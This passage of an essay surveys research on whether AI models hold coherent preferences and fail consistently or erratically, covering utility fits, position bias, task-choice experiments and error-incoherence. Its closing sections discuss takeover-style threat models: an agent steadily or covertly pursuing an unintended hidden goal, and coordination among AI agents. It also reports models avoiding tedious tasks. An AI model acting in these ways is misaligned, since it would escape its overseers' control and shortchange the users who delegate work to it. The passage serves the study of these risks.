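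The low scores for irrelevant alternatives mean that adding a useless third option changed how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, which would turn 3 to 1 into about 46 to 1. The ranking of the two portfolios was more stable than the strength of the preference.

Llama 3.1 is the oldest and one of the smallest models in the table, and its good scores do not make it the most rational. A model that tossed a coin would score 1 in both of the last two columns, because its odds would always be even. Llama's choices were closer to coin tosses, and an extra percentage point of return shifted their log-odds about one-fortieth as much as it shifted Gemma's. Both scores therefore penalise models with decisive preferences.

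Consistent models also disagreed with one another. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk by fitting the formula

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one with 5% and 10%. Under the formula, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Neither choice is a mistake, but a customer who delegated the decision would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she used. Fine-tuning could change this. Buchanan and Foster trained a Llama model towards two different levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched both targets closely.

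### What averaging over option order hides

Buchanan and Foster calculate most of their scores, including those for transitivity, after correcting for the order of the options. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are the sum of 1 for a real preference between the portfolios and 2 for a bias towards the letter A. When the favoured portfolio is A, the total is 3, and the model answers "A" 95% of the time. When the options are swapped, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and it still answers "A" 73% of the time. The correction takes half the difference between the totals, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is exactly the real preference. But a user who asks this model only once will usually get whichever portfolio is listed first.

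Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options by arguing that a model that picks the same letter both times is expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging also made the fitted utilities predict choices better across many models.

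That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging cancels any constant pull towards a letter and would improve the predictions even if the pull were a mere defect. The sums in the car example are also too far apart to show whether GPT-4o is indifferent at $3,000 or has a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described. If it were exactly indifferent, a few extra dollars should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" at $3,500 and $4,000, it might have a gap, or simply a strong pull towards the letter.

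### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's ranking of outcomes works like a person's desires, the model should try harder when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had the models choose between political policies, and between saving lives that differed by religion, by nationality or by animal species. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in each of the four areas.

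The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared 8,400 pairs of entries, one from each version, and judged which was better without knowing what the sponsor would fund.

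| What differed between the two prompts | Entry compared | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome | Highly ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal for effort or none | Direct appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" at the task | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the highly ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the incentive had no detectable effect. Offering an outcome that the model ranked much higher than the alternative worked no better than offering one it ranked slightly higher. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. The other comparisons show that the models could write better entries and that the judges could recognise them.

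Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of a motive. Their result supports this for writing quality, but it has other possible explanations. In a direct appeal, the user states what they want, whereas a model promised an outcome has to infer that it should work harder. The model may also treat the sponsor as fictional. It cannot have ignored the promises completely, since harmful ones made its work worse, but developers train models specifically to avoid helping with harm, which may explain that effect. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models.

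### Choosing a task and then doing it

In these experiments, the models' choices had no consequences for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made twenty models start on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a shorter or a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 numbers into Roman numerals. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, most of them from Quora. In a third, it chose between professional tasks from different industries, and the researchers stopped its work after 300 tokens, though the model did not know they would.

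The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question over an ordinary one only about 14% of the time.

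The models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had constructed from what models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure". It may partly reflect a preference for polished wording, because a language model helped write these questions while people wrote the others, and the models generally preferred well-written prompts.

An aversion to tedium looks like a human trait, and few developers would want it in software they sell for routine work. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain why models show it. The models might have acquired it by imitating human writers, but the researchers could not test where it came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before fine-tuning.

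These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because a preference may influence which task a model picks without making it work harder for a reward. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar finding by Slama and colleagues that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. For the questions, the correlation between capability and how often these preferences occurred was −0.67. Wang and colleagues counted the choices as the models made them, without averaging out the effect of position. When they left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. More capable models may therefore seem more coherent partly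 because they have less position bias.

Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all models more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. This is the better standard for someone who delegates a decision, since the model will see the options only once, in one order. Averaging over different orders is more useful for finding out what a model would favour if the order didn't matter.

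### How much of an error is erratic

Choices between a kayak and an apartment have no correct answer. When a task does have one, researchers can test whether a model keeps making the same mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, squared bias plus variance, that explained why crude rules can predict well. In their study, the variance comes from differences between a fixed model's many attempts at the same task, rather than from learning from different samples.

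They define *error-incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from this variation:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence over a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0. Its variance is 100, which makes its error-incoherence 1, though its average squared error is the same as the first model's. A model that answers 100 or 120 equally often has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

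A model can make few errors and still have high error-incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variance. If training cuts a model's squared bias from 80 to 2 and its variance from 20 to 8, its total error falls from 100 to 10, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The model has become far more accurate and less erratic in absolute terms, although variance now makes up most of its remaining error.

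Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairing real software faults, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the software faults, they recorded which tests each repair passed. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For multiple-choice questions, they measured error with logarithms of probabilities instead of squared differences, but other versions of the formula gave similar results.

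### Reasoning length, model size and averaging

In every model and task that Hägele and colleagues examined, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so this might only show that models fail erratically on hard questions. To check, they split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but noticeably more of their error was erratic.

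When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Claude Sonnet 4, so long reasoning may not itself cause erratic errors. A likely explanation is that a model that goes wrong on a particular attempt also writes more, while a larger budget gives it room to notice and correct mistakes.

Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, but the trend was noisy.

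Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a small artificial experiment, in which they trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each transformer then had to move towards that point on its own, basing each step on its previous ones. Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers suggest that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

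In one survey, one group of people ranked the intelligence of AI models, animals, humans and organisations, and another group ranked their coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence about machines, because the survey records impressions, and people may know more about the contradictions of those they consider clever.

Averaging several attempts made the errors of o4-mini much less erratic. Averaging independent attempts divides the variance by their number but leaves the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 40 and the variance is 60, averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 15 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. With 32 attempts, error-incoherence falls to about 4%, but the error of 40 from bias remains. Averaging would therefore do little against anchoring, which pulled the estimates of all seven models in Kraishan's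 experiment in the same direction. It is also impractical for many actions in the world, such as deleting a customer's only database, because the agent can't undo them and try again.

An agent can also pursue a consistent goal and still produce varied results. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a consistent aim, but a record of the windows would look erratic. Hägele and colleagues measured distance from a correct answer or a set of passed tests, so their method might not detect an agent that pursued one hidden goal by varied means. They acknowledge that measuring hidden goals remains important, and say they chose tasks with clear targets because bias has no meaning without one.

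Their tasks also gave developers little opportunity to reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into error from failing to meet the training objective and error from an objective that differs from what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance, but it does not correct a badly chosen objective. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the consistent error it produces will become the main kind of error.

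### Orderly choices and erratic failures in the same model

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still fail unpredictably, because the studies measure these on very different tasks. In the preference tests a model usually answers with a single letter, whereas repairing software may take dozens of actions, and a mistake in any of them can change all the later ones. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a random error, a model will finish a 1,000-step task without an error only about 37% of the time.

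Preference tests also remove some of the variation that error-incoherence measures. Mazeika and colleagues checked their fitted utilities against only the option that the model chose more often in each pair. If a model chose its favourite of any two outcomes only 60% of the time, utilities that identified every favourite would score 100% by this method but predict only 60% of single answers. Hägele and colleagues also made o4-mini's errors less erratic by combining repeated answers, so part of the contrast between orderly preferences and disorderly failures comes from the methods. The methods cannot explain all of the contrast, because Wang and colleagues counted the choices as the models made them and still found fewer circular preferences among more capable models on the Quora questions.

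Nobody has yet measured the consistency of both preferences and errors in the same models under the same conditions. A useful experiment would let an agent choose a goal, have it pursue that goal in many runs of a long task, and record whether its failures tend towards the same alternative outcome or different ones.

### A wrong goal or an accident

If advanced AI mostly fails in consistent ways, the worry is the one Omohundro and Yudkowsky described, that a capable system will steadily pursue a goal nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues expect that mostly erratic failures would be more like industrial accidents, in which a system that usually does its job does something senseless at a bad moment.

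Consistent failures are easier to find in tests if the tests include the situation that triggers them and the system behaves as it would in real use. GPT-4o's implied exchange rate between American and Japanese lives was found because it appeared across many questions. But every copy of the model shares such a preference, so asking copies to check one another will not remove it. Developers have to change what the model learned or limit what it can do.

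Rare, random failures are easy to miss. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it. A company that runs a million tasks should expect about 100 disasters. Independent checks, repeated attempts, backups and the ability to undo actions help against these failures, because another attempt is unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

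Hägele and colleagues think accidents are more likely than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, at least for systems working on complex tasks. Their evidence comes from individual models from 2025 on tasks with well-chosen targets, and it is better evidence of what share of errors are erratic than of how much harm each kind would do. METR's August 2026 report of sustained coordination among AI agents is evidence that not all failures will be erratic.

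An agent could also pursue a wrong goal consistently but carry it out erratically. Its incompetence would protect people only if they caught and stopped it early, because it could eventually succeed by trying repeatedly, just as an unreliable model can eventually find a proof.
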